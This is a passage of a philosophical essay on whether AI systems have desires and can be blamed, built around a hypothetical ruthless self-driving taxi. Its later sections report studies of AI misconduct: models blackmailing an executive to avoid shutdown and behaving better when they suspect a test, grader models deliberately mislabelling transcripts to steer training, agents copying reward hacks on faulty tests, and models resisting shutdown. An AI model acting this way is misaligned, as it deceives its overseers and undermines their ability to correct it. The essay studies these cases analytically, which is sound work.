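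Not every kind of learning seems to produce goals, though. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares two systems, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. After each image, the training procedure supplied the correct label and adjusted the network, and AlexNet's answer didn't affect which image came next. DQN learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Its moves changed what it saw next, and a move that earned no points immediately could lead to points later.

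DQN therefore learned to do things because of their consequences, which AlexNet could not do. Butlin concludes that DQN is an agent with goals, while AlexNet merely has a function, as a heart does. By this standard, a taxi that takes a detour now to earn more later is also an agent with goals. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* ascribes a richer form of agency to systems that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead, as Tesber apparently does.

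### Learning from reward

Arpaly and Schroeder, whose account of blame the argument uses, hold a third theory. They think to want something for its own sake is to have a reward system that responds to representations of it by making a learning signal more likely. Altehenger and colleagues illustrate this with a dancer called Louis. His partner Ella moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. If he didn't fully expect the smile, it triggers a learning signal in his brain that strengthens the link between seeing her step and making his. On this theory, Louis wants people to smile at him because his reward system responds to smiles in this way.

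Programs that learn from reward do something similar with numbers. Suppose Tesber tries a short cut from which it expects a reward of 0.2, and the trip turns out to be so profitable that the reward is 1. The error is the reward minus the expected value:

1 − 0.2 = 0.8

With a learning rate of 0.1, the taxi corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error:

0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28

If the shortcut is rewarded again, the error is 0.72 and the estimate rises to 0.352. The error shrinks as the reward becomes less surprising. If the shortcut had gone unrewarded the first time, the error would have been −0.2 and the estimate would have dropped to 0.18.

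On this theory, Tesber wants profit because representing a profit produces the reward. The short cut matters to it only as a means, and the 0.28 is what it now expects from the short cut, not the desire itself. The method Butlin describes also handles later rewards by adding the estimated value of the next situation, slightly discounted, to the immediate reward. Driving to an empty station earns nothing, but if passengers usually turn up there, the taxi will come to value the drive.

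The theory strangely implies that if engineers changed Tesber overnight so that passengers' thanks produced the reward instead of profit, it would want thanks the next morning while still doing everything it had learned to do for profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that learning-based theories have the least initial plausibility of all the theories it considers. They imply that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or being moved to do anything about the weather.

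Defenders rely on evidence from the brain. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan describes an experiment in which rats heard a tone and then received stimulation to the brain areas that release dopamine. Their auditory cortex reorganised to process that tone better, but it did not do so when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there. So dopamine seems to drive learning, at least in rats. But wanting something also usually comes with action and pleasure, so defenders need a further argument to show that wanting *consists* in dopamine-driven learning.

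The same machine can have different desires under different theories. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, points out that a system trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal. A self-driving taxi trained where speeding was always profitable might keep speeding in a town where the fines exceed its earnings. Its dispositions suggest that it wants speed, even though its reward system suggests that it wants profit. This difference hardly affects the question of blame, because neither desire is a desire to avoid killing people.

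### Dispositions to feel

The fourth theory is the least favourable to machines. On this view, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when you seem to have it and displeasure when you don't. Galen Strawson supported it by imagining the Weather Watchers, creatures that can't move but enjoy sunshine and dread storms. They seem to want sunshine although they have no disposition to do anything about it.

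On this theory, Tesber has no desires if it has no feelings. Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody knows which physical or functional properties give rise to feelings, so we can't rule out that AI systems have them. That is true, but it doesn't give us a reason to think the taxi has desires.

There is some evidence that people can want things they don't enjoy. Tan describes a study of hospitalised heroin users who had to press a lever three thousand times within 45 minutes to get another injection. They did so for a dose of morphine as low as 3.75 milligrams, which they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. A defender of the feeling theory could answer that the users hated the thought of going without the drug.

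Besides these four theories, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes others on which wanting something means believing that it is good, or having it appear good to you. Tesber would then have to see profit as good as well as pursue it, which is a demanding condition for a taxi to meet. But rats plainly want to get away from cats, and they don't seem to represent anything as good.

Other philosophers think a state is a desire if it has enough of the usual features of desire, none of which is essential. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) conclude that on a wide range of accounts, systems like language agents can have desires. Language agents are programs that use a language model to pursue goals, which they can store as English sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini grant that some functionalists may disagree because these systems' internal workings are so different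 from ours.

### A model that has stopped learning

Tesber learns on the road, but many language models learn only during training. The developer then fixes their weights, the numbers that determine how they respond, and conversations with users don't change them.

Language models do undergo reward-based learning during training. As Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs*, developers first train a model to predict text and then reward it for following instructions and for solving problems whose answers a program can check. But the training program calculates the rewards and adjusts the weights, and developers don't ship that program with the model. The LessWrong post *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends calling the trained network a "policy", because calling it an "agent" assumes that it is one. Taken strictly, the reward theory implies that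 a policy has no desires, because no part of it produces a learning signal.

It is hard to accept that a system can have desires only if it can still learn. Suppose the manufacturer switches off learning in one of two identical self-driving taxis, and the next night both run a man over after the same calculation. On this view, only the taxi that can still learn would want profit, so only that one could be blameworthy. We don't think this way about people either, since we accept that a man whose brain injury keeps him from forming new habits still wants his lunch.

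Part of the reward system may remain after training. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a reward system in trained models. They found "value neurons", whose activity predicts whether the model will get a problem right, even before it starts to answer. Fewer than one per cent of the neurons in a layer were enough to make these predictions. They also found "dopamine neurons", which track errors in the predictions, becoming more active when the reasoning goes unexpectedly well and less active when it goes wrong.

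Xu and colleagues silenced the top one per cent of value neurons in one layer of a model at a time. Across the four layers they tried, the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent. Silencing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6 per cent. They call this preliminary evidence, and it doesn't show that anything in the model learns from these signals. In the taxi example, they found something like the 0.2 and the 0.8, but not the step that produces 0.28.

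A model can also adapt within a conversation, for instance by dropping an approach the user disliked. Someone might count this as learning, but the weights stay the same, and it isn't clear that a reward signal is involved.

It seems more promising to say that past learning settled what the system wants and that the system still wants it after the learning stops. Butlin's view allows for this, because he thinks that goals depend on a system's history. One then has to give up Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire while keeping their theory of blame. That is consistent, since their condition for blame refers to intrinsic desires but doesn't define them.

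### The Chinese room

All these replies assume that a machine's states can be *about* something, such as profit or a man in the road. John Searle questioned this in 1980 by imagining a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to hand out in response to those he receives. His answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he doesn't know what any of the characters mean. Searle argued that a computer running a program does no more than this man, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

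The story can be adapted to desire if the characters encode what Tesber's cameras pick up and the rulebook is Tesber's program. The man looks up the right response and hands out a character that means "drive on". He doesn't want profit, and he doesn't know that there is a road.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and we shouldn't expect a part to want what the whole wants. None of Louis's brain cells wants Ella to smile. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Altehenger and colleagues don't go into the dispute, but they call such arguments highly controversial, say they find them unconvincing, and cite a 1986 rejoinder by Georges Rey. The man's honest report that he understands nothing may not settle the matter, because he might not be aware of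 everything that goes on in him when he follows a million memorised rules.

### Derived meaning and sampling

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) updates Searle's argument. In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. If you look into the yard and think "there is a dog", your thought is about the dog whether or not anybody interprets it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If there is no dog, you have made a mistake, whereas a thermometer that gives a wrong reading has only malfunctioned.

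Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. We don't blame someone for harm done during an epileptic seizure, because the movements express no commitment. Making a commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard an action as one's own, and Keshet equates this kind of agency with free will. He says language models have neither capacity, so they are not responsible for anything.

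Keshet also rejects the idea that a model chooses what to write. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and a sampling procedure picks one. If "stop" gets 0.7 and "drive" gets 0.3, the same input will lead to "drive" about three times in ten. Keshet is surely right that this variation is not a change of mind, since randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an action.

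But this leaves open whether a motive produced the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The question remains even if one turns the randomness off and always takes the most probable token. He also describes models as learning statistical patterns from text by predicting the next token, which sounds like AlexNet learning its labels. He leaves out the later stage that Arbel and colleagues describe, in which models learn from rewards to persist with a problem and abandon approaches that fail. By Butlin's test, that looks more like the kind of learning that produces goals.

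Attributability also requires less than commitment. Huckleberry Finn thinks it is wrong to help Jim, yet we can still give him credit for the concern that moves him to do it. If an agent can show good will through an act it disowns, it can presumably show a lack of good will that way too.

Still, if nothing in a machine is intrinsically about anything, then Tesber's desire is a desire for profit only because we interpret it that way. Philosophers who follow Daniel Dennett would say that this contrast between intrinsic and attributed desires is confused. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as though it has them, which he called taking the intentional stance. Ward uses this stance to define when an AI system is an agent, and Altehenger and colleagues think it fairly obvious that many systems qualify. Keshet replies that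 the stance is a tool for prediction. The usefulness of treating a system as having beliefs doesn't show that those beliefs mean anything to the system.

Functionalism offers more than a useful description of a system, because it identifies mental states by the causal roles they play inside the system. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists are concerned with what happens between input and output, so this reply misses their point. The man in the Chinese room and a fluent speaker could give the same answers through very different internal processes, and a functionalist can say that only the speaker understands.

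Functionalists can also explain where the meaning comes from. Butlin illustrates Fred Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to peck at red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are in front of it, and because of that connection, learning gives the state control over pecking. The state then represents red pellets without needing an outside interpreter. If a taxi learned to slow down for icy roads in the same way, its internal state would be about ice for the same kind of reason.

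This works less well for functions that come straight from a designer. If a state in Tesber is about profit only because an engineer intended it to be, it looks much like the thermometer's reading. So Altehenger and colleagues would do better to rely on what the taxi has learned than on what its makers intended. Keshet could insist that even the learned state means nothing *to* the taxi. If he means that the taxi feels nothing, he needs to show that desire requires feeling, and only one of the four theories includes that requirement.

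### What has the desire

When a taxi causes harm, we at least know what we are blaming. This is less clear when a delivery firm uses a language model to schedule its vans. Suppose the firm tells the model to cut costs, and gives it a memory file and access to the garage's booking system. The model cancels a brake inspection, and a van hits a cyclist.

If something here cared too little about the cyclist, it might be the trained model, which many other customers also use, or the running instance that sent the cancellation. It might also be the whole agent, including its memory and tools, or Max, a hard-nosed dispatcher, if the firm told the model to play that character.

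Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that language model agents have a stable identity. The model keeps no record of past exchanges unless someone feeds the text back in. It can respond differently to the same prompt, and a small change in wording can have a large effect on the response. A memory file doesn't solve this, because it only adds text to the input of a model that stays the same. Two agents can also use the same model and share part of their memory, so it is unclear whether there are two. Tools leave a record of what the system did, but the same instruction may lead it to do something else next time.

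Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that people are changeable too, but reply that a human being continues to exist however anyone describes her, whereas what counts as the same AI agent can depend on a prompt.

Whether the agent lasts may not matter much for blame. A driver who ran someone over out of greed and died a minute later was still ruthless. Sensitivity to wording is more of a problem. If the scheduler would have kept the inspection had the firm written "reduce spending" instead of "cut costs", it probably didn't give cyclists any settled weight. Oddly, the nearby-worlds test would count this in favour of blame, since the system could easily have acted as if it cared.

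Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets her way, it makes more sense to treat them as a single agent and punish both. Similarly, a model that launches seventeen copies of itself might be one agent or eighteen, depending on whether the copies pursue shared goals.

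They admit that this is hard to apply. Copies may inherit only part of the original's memory, models from different companies can work together, and some instances exist only for a few minutes. No one can determine a system's goals simply by inspecting its weights, either. Copies may matter to some models. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held the only copy of them.

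An approach that aims to deter harmful behaviour only requires that a system act as if it had goals. An argument about blameworthiness requires real desires, but it can use the same method of looking for whatever has the goals that led to the harm. By that method, Max is an unlikely culprit. An actor who plays a murderer wants applause and doesn't want anyone to die, but if he cancelled a real brake inspection while in character, we would blame the actor.

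An employee told to cut costs usually has only an instrumental desire to cut them, as a means to something else such as keeping his job. The scheduler may likewise pursue lower costs only because training gave it a desire to do as it is told. Arpaly and Schroeder's condition concerns intrinsic desires, so it depends on how much weight the model gives to people's safety when its instructions don't mention it. If the model gives safety no weight, the lack of concern belongs to the trained model, although the model could not have cancelled the inspection without the rest of the agent. A homework tutor running on the same model would then have the same lack of concern, even if it had never been in a position to hurt anyone.

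## What conduct shows about a system's motives

We know what Tesber wants because we read it in the story. People investigating a real accident would know only that a taxi drove over a man at night. The taxi might have wanted to save time, but it might also have failed to see him, mistaken him for a bin bag, or followed an order never to stop in that lane. A single act nearly always fits several motives, and this is also true of people. We usually find out which motive a person had by looking at what else they do.

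### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the investigators rebuild the lane on a test track, lay a lifelike dummy on the ground, and send the taxi down it many times. They first turn on the street lights. If the taxi now stops, it probably hadn't detected the man, which is an excuse. If it drives on, they test its brakes, check how its software classified the shape, and read its instructions for anything that required it to keep going.

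Another test is to vary how long stopping would delay the taxi. A taxi that stops when the delay is ten seconds but not when it is two minutes gives a human life some weight, though far too little. A final test is to put passengers in the back who are looking out of the window. If the taxi stops only when they are there, it can evidently detect a man and brake in time, which rules out most excuses for not stopping. Concern for the man can't explain why it stopped, because the passengers make no difference to what he stands to lose.

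Another rival explanation for a language model's conduct is that the model is imitating a role. It has learned from many stories about ruthless machines, and it may simply be producing what such a machine would do next.

Some tests of this kind are uninformative. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests. A system passes a severe test for a trait only if it would almost certainly have failed without that trait. A self-driving taxi that stops for a dummy in daylight, with engineers standing around, has not passed a severe test of good will, because an indifferent taxi might well stop too.

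Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put language models into simulated jobs and looked for serious misconduct. To distinguish mistakes from motivated misconduct, they considered what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote while reasoning, and how its conduct changed in similar runs. They treated the written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

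In one simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company. At his request, it removed from the accounts a line recording a $35,000 transfer to him, and it never mentioned fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it spotted the problem with the figures and refused to send them to investors. The model could therefore recognise the problem, but we can't tell whether it failed to notice it in the first run or noticed and didn't care.

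### How a system weighs its errors

Some systems make thousands of similar decisions, so it is easier to see what they give weight to. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from different groups relative to one another, rather than on the outcomes for those groups. They think this concern shows in the thresholds the decision-maker applies.

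Imagine a program that selects benefit claims for a fraud investigation. For each claimant, it estimates the probability *p* that the claim is fraudulent. Let cFP be the cost it assigns to a false alarm, or false positive, and cFN the cost it assigns to missing a fraud, a false negative. Flagging the claimant has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × cFP, and leaving her alone has an expected cost of *p* × cFN. The program should therefore flag her if

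*p* × cFN > (1 − *p*) × cFP,

which is the same as

*p* > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

If both errors have a weight of 1, the threshold is 0.5. Now suppose the program gives false alarms a weight of only 0.25 for claimants from one district. The threshold there is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. A claimant with a probability of 0.3 will face an investigation if she lives in that district but not if she lives elsewhere. The program assigns her the same probability in both cases, but it gives less weight to wrongly accusing her if she lives in that district.

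A false belief could have put the same woman under investigation. If the program used a threshold of 0.5 everywhere but wrongly put her probability at 0.6, the fault would lie in the estimate. Unequal results do not show unequal concern either. If 30 in every 100 claimants in one district have probabilities above 0.5, and 10 in every 100 in another, a single threshold of 0.5 will flag claimants in the first district at three times the rate.

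The threshold shows only the ratio of the weights the program gives to false alarms and misses. The program would also reach 0.2 if it kept the weight of a false alarm at 1 and raised the weight of a miss to 4, since 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. In a fraud office, that change would show no more concern for the claimant, who is harmed by false alarms rather than misses. But if the program selected patients for a cancer scan, a lower threshold for one group might mean that it cared more about that group's undetected tumours. We have to know whom each kind of error harms before we can infer concern from the threshold.

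Equal thresholds are also compatible with caring about nobody, since the threshold is still 0.5 if the program gives both errors a weight of 0.01. To measure how much it cares in absolute terms, we would have to see what it will give up to avoid a mistake. Suppose it values avoiding either error at *c* euros and can pay a caseworker to establish the facts. Without the check, it would leave a claimant at 0.3 alone, at an expected loss of 0.3*c* euros. If it refuses to pay three euros for the check, it values getting her case right at less than ten euros.

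Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, wants to examine algorithms within the organisations that use them rather than judge them by their statistical properties, which he thinks have at best an unclear relationship to what happens to people. This seems right about harm, since the same flag might lead to a phone call in one office and to months without money in another. The organisation also matters for motives, because if a manager typed in the 0.2, the program is only applying it, and the number is evidence of how much the manager cares.

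### The blackmail experiments

The best-known attempt to draw out bad motives in language models is *Agentic Misalignment*, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers had models handle email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Many models threatened to expose the affair. The blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over the model's goals, so it wasn't random.

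They also asked Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but only in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

The model held back more when it thought the executive was invented. This counts against the idea that it was joining in with an obvious fiction, since nobody gets hurt in a fiction and it would have had less reason to hold back. Concern for the executive can't explain the better behaviour either, because the model thought he didn't exist. It looks more like the model behaved better because it suspected it was being watched.

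But the researchers sorted these runs afterwards by what the model had said, and didn't control when it would think the situation was real. Whatever inclined the model to blackmail someone might also have inclined it to call the scenario real, just as people sometimes decide first and find a justification later. The choice was also artificial. Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers as saying they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm". A choice between two bad options shows how an agent ranks them, but little about what it would have done if it had a decent third option.

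A later experiment, described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), used a tool that finds, for each word, the internal activity that makes a model more likely to say that word later. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in this scenario, the tool picked up "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to such words and ran the scenario again, the blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent.

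So the suspicion of a test was stopping Sonnet 4.5 from blackmailing people some of the time, unless suppressing the patterns linked to that suspicion also disrupted something else. With those patterns suppressed, the model still refrained in 93 per cent of runs. If we take the result at face value, it had some disposition not to blackmail people that didn't depend on thinking it was in a test, but that wasn't always strong enough to stop it.

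In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) favour imitation as an explanation of the original blackmail. Claude's safety training at that time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model was given an email account to run, it took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AI systems behave in stories. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

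Researchers also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. If different stories produce different conduct, stories are probably part of the cause of that conduct. The model could still have a motive, since people pick up some of their desires from stories, and someone who learned cruelty from films is still cruel. The effect of the name is harder to reconcile with a motive. If a man were considerate only when people called him by his own name, we would wonder whether he was considerate at all.

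According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter account of the same research, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed the test without blackmailing anyone, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time. The test was no longer severe for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained them on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

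Their other training experiments provide better evidence about motives. Showing Sonnet 4 thousands of examples in which an AI resisted such temptations reduced its misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate dropped to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked just as well. One would expect training on advice to improve the model's own conduct if it had changed what the model gives weight to, but not if it had only taught the model the right answer to one sort of test.

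### Labels that follow their consequences

Developers often use one language model to grade another's work, and the clearest evidence of a motive in a current model comes from this task. Lynch and colleagues had models read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction, for instance to help run an experiment meant to distress AI systems or to keep a citizen-surveillance programme going. The grader had to say whether Sonnet had complied with its operator's instructions, which it plainly had not.

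In one version, the prompt explained that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would serve as negative examples in training, so a truthful label would teach future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4 per cent. In another version, the "compliant" transcripts served as the negative examples instead, and the error rates fell to 16.7 and 3.3 per cent respectively.

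The transcripts were the same in both versions, so poor reading is an unlikely explanation for the errors. Obedience doesn't explain them either, since an obedient grader would have given the correct label each time. The versions differed in whether a correct label would lead to something the graders objected to, and some graders cited this in their reasoning.

An ambiguity in the question made the false label easier to justify. Some graders argued that a model which refuses for ethical reasons is complying with its developer's deeper wishes. When the researchers specified that any refusal counted as non-compliance, Mythos Preview mislabelled only 6.7 per cent of transcripts, but in 75.6 per cent of cases it returned no valid label, mostly because it declined to take part. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the false labels, however. When the researchers kept the original question and added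 an option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the false label in 16.7 per cent of cases.

These models seem to have cared about people under surveillance, or about the AI systems in the experiment, and too little about telling the truth, so their motive doesn't look like indifference. The same method can therefore find evidence of partial good will. It can't easily rule out imitation, since a model trained to be a principled character might do what it expects such a character to do. Models from other companies mislabelled far less often (GPT-5.5 did so in 11.1 per cent of cases), but the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models tend to regard as morally important.

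### Agents that copy a cheat

A system's conduct can also change depending on the other systems around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still pass by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. This is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

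Most of the 17 experiments used a model called gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Agents in teams could look at a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the possibility that agents who picked up bad behaviour from others in a real incident were already looking for ways to cheat, and so were especially open to suggestion. That can't be the main explanation of Vaid's results, because he chose which agents would see a cheat in most of his experiments.

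One of two other explanations Vaid considers is that agents treat the word "accepted" as permission. He tested this by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When the cheat was recorded as accepted, 96 per cent copied it. This fell to 68 per cent when he added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. An agent that cheats because it mistakenly believes the people in charge don't mind has something like an excuse.

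But 68 per cent of agents still copied the cheat after reading that someone was penalised for it. The other explanation is that a teammate's code shows agents how to cheat. If so, many of the agents who behaved well alone may have done so only because they hadn't worked out a method, and their honesty was no evidence of good will. Both explanations seem partly right. The label made a difference of 28 percentage points in this comparison, so permission seems to matter, but it can hardly explain the agents who cheated without it.

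Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so the situation doesn't force a model to cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### One motive or none

An agent that is honest when alone and cheats in company may have the same motives in both cases, because its conduct can change when its beliefs do. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 10 to getting its work accepted and a weight of 6 to following the rules. Working alone, it puts the chance that a cheat will get through at 0.3, so cheating is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3, which is less than 6, and it follows the rules. After it sees a teammate cheat successfully, it raises the chance to 0.9, so cheating is worth 9 and it cheats, though both weights are unchanged.

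People are like this too. A clerk who moves to an office where everyone fiddles their expenses, and starts doing it himself once he finds out, hasn't necessarily become greedier. Perhaps he never cared much about honesty and had only been afraid of getting caught. We can then learn something about what he was like in the old office from how he acts in the new one.

To tell whether a motive explains an agent's conduct, we should ask what makes that conduct change. A motive can explain why an agent responds to the chance of acceptance, the consequences of a label or being watched, since all of these affect whether it gets what it wants. It can't easily explain a response to things that don't affect this, and some of Vaid's results show such a response. Agents copied another agent's cheats in 48 of 84 cases, but the experimenters' cheats in only 11 of 84. An agent that simply wanted its work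 accepted would have no reason to favor another agent's code, unless the experimenters' code was harder to use.

The habit was also rather short-lived. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents still in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. The increase therefore depended mostly on the conversation and hardly at all on the underlying model. In the experiments with networks of 256 agents, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem, even though cheating had spread on the first.

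I think the label experiment is fairly good evidence of a motive, because the errors varied with the one thing a motive would make relevant. The cheating looks more like a mixture of weak concern for rules and plain imitation. It also provides little evidence about good will, since a program passing a faulty test wouldn't have hurt anyone.

Showing that a system *lacks* good will takes two kinds of evidence. First, its conduct must not respond to what happens to people. For example, a self-driving taxi might drive on whether there is one man in the lane or five. Second, its conduct must respond to something else, such as a few euros of profit. Otherwise, the system lacks good will only in the sense that a falling stone does. An agent whose behaviour changes with every rewording of its instructions may not meet this second condition.

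### Looking inside the system

All this testing might seem indirect, because engineers can record every number in a neural network, whereas they can't read a taxi driver's mind. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, whom Friedman and Duede quote, argue that although we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, we have "perfect internal access" to them.

Friedman and Duede think access to a model's internal activity is less useful than it sounds. Researchers typically use a probe, a small program that learns to predict from this activity whether, say, the sentence the model is reading is true. If the probe does well, they conclude that the model represents truth. But the probe might instead have learned to detect whether experts widely believe the sentence, because the two nearly always go together. One early probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on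 sentences containing "not".

Even a probe that tracked truth might not be tracking *belief*. A barrister may proceed on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Philosophers call this acceptance, and it can guide action just as belief does. A belief stays the same from one setting to another and responds to evidence, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. We can tell them apart only by watching what the agent does when the stakes and the evidence change. Friedman and Duede conclude that internal measurements can't replace observing behaviour across many contexts.

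They compare this with an argument from neuroscience. Nobody who studied an ostrich feather on its own would discover that birds fly. Once we have seen birds flapping their wings, we can usefully ask what feathers contribute to flight.

Sutradhar and Roger's experiment in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) shows how the two kinds of evidence can diverge. They wanted models to believe any false statement in a marked part of the prompt, for example that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. An ordinary model that went along with such a statement usually mentioned where it came from. After training on documents about ten thousand other false facts, the model treated new ones as its own knowledge in 86 per cent of answers to simple questions, up from 9 per cent.

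Because the model might have learned only to play along, the researchers also examined its internal activity with the same kind of tool that detected "fake" in Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt contained a false statement, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared internally in the untrained model but mostly not in the trained one, which suggests that the trained model believed the statement. However, when a user challenged its answers, the trained model backed down more readily than models that had each learned a single false fact from thousands of documents, so the internal reading alone would have made its belief look firmer than it was.

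An act is evidence of a motive only in combination with what the agent believed. If a model threatens an executive it believes is fictional, it hasn't shown indifference to a real person. Sutradhar and Roger tried their method on scenarios like the blackmail one and found that it did not clearly work better than putting the same statement in an ordinary prompt. They don't claim that the models believed what the prompt said about the models' situation, because behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes a statement or is only going along with it.

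Behaviour is also limited as evidence of motives, as Friedman and Duede partly concede. Good conduct in one setting doesn't guarantee good conduct in another, and a system may behave differently because it has noticed that someone is watching. Watching Sonnet 4.5 refrain from blackmail could not have shown how much its restraint depended on suspecting a test. The researchers found out by changing something inside the model, but they still had to see it begin to blackmail people to know that the suspicion mattered.

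Friedman and Duede would also be content to leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, because they mainly want to know when these systems are safe to use. But at least on Arpaly and Schroeder's account, someone who wants to blame a system has to settle whether it has them.

Suppose the investigators inspect the taxi's software and find a setting called "value of pedestrian's life" set to zero. This would be damning if the setting affects how the taxi drives, but the name alone doesn't show that it does. A careless programmer might have left it there years ago, connected to nothing. To find out, the investigators would have to raise the number, send the taxi down the lane again, and see whether it stops.

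## Whether blame requires inner experience

Suppose the investigators raise the number and the taxi stops. They now have good evidence that the taxi detected the man and gave his life no weight. A sceptic could accept this and still refuse to blame the taxi, because it probably feels nothing, including impatience when it drove on or shame if anyone calls it ruthless. The sceptic might say that the taxi isn't conscious, but "conscious" has more than one meaning, and the difference matters for blame.

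### Felt experience and available information

Philosophers call the felt side of the mind, such as the pain of a burn or the way coffee smells to the person drinking it, *phenomenal consciousness*. *Access consciousness* is having information available for reasoning, planning, speaking and controlling one's actions. If you remember that the stove is hot, warn a guest about it and keep your own hand away, you have access to that information, whether or not remembering it feels like anything.

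In people, functioning and experience normally go together. To separate them, philosophers imagine a zombie, a being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experiences. If it touches a hot stove, it screams, pulls its hand away and takes more care next time, but it feels no pain.

Neil Levy argued in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that responsibility requires conscious access to information but not feeling. According to Caruso's *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015), Levy thinks we are responsible for an action only if we are conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance. Shepherd and Levy explain why in *Consciousness and Morality* (2020). Information that is conscious in the access sense reaches many parts of the mind at once, so a person can check what she is about to do against her values and plans. If she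 can't make this check, her action hardly expresses her will.

One example is Ken Parks, a sleepwalker whose case Hatcher recounts. One night in 1987, Parks drove to his mother-in-law's home and stabbed her. A court acquitted him of murder because he had been asleep. Levy can explain how Parks could drive while asleep, since driving was a routine Parks had learned thoroughly while awake. But Parks could not compare the stabbing with anything he cared about.

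Suppose, similarly, that a taxi's parking sensor registers a man in the road but never passes this on to the route-planning software. On Levy's view, that taxi would have something like an excuse. Tesber would not, because it used the man's presence to work out what would pay best.

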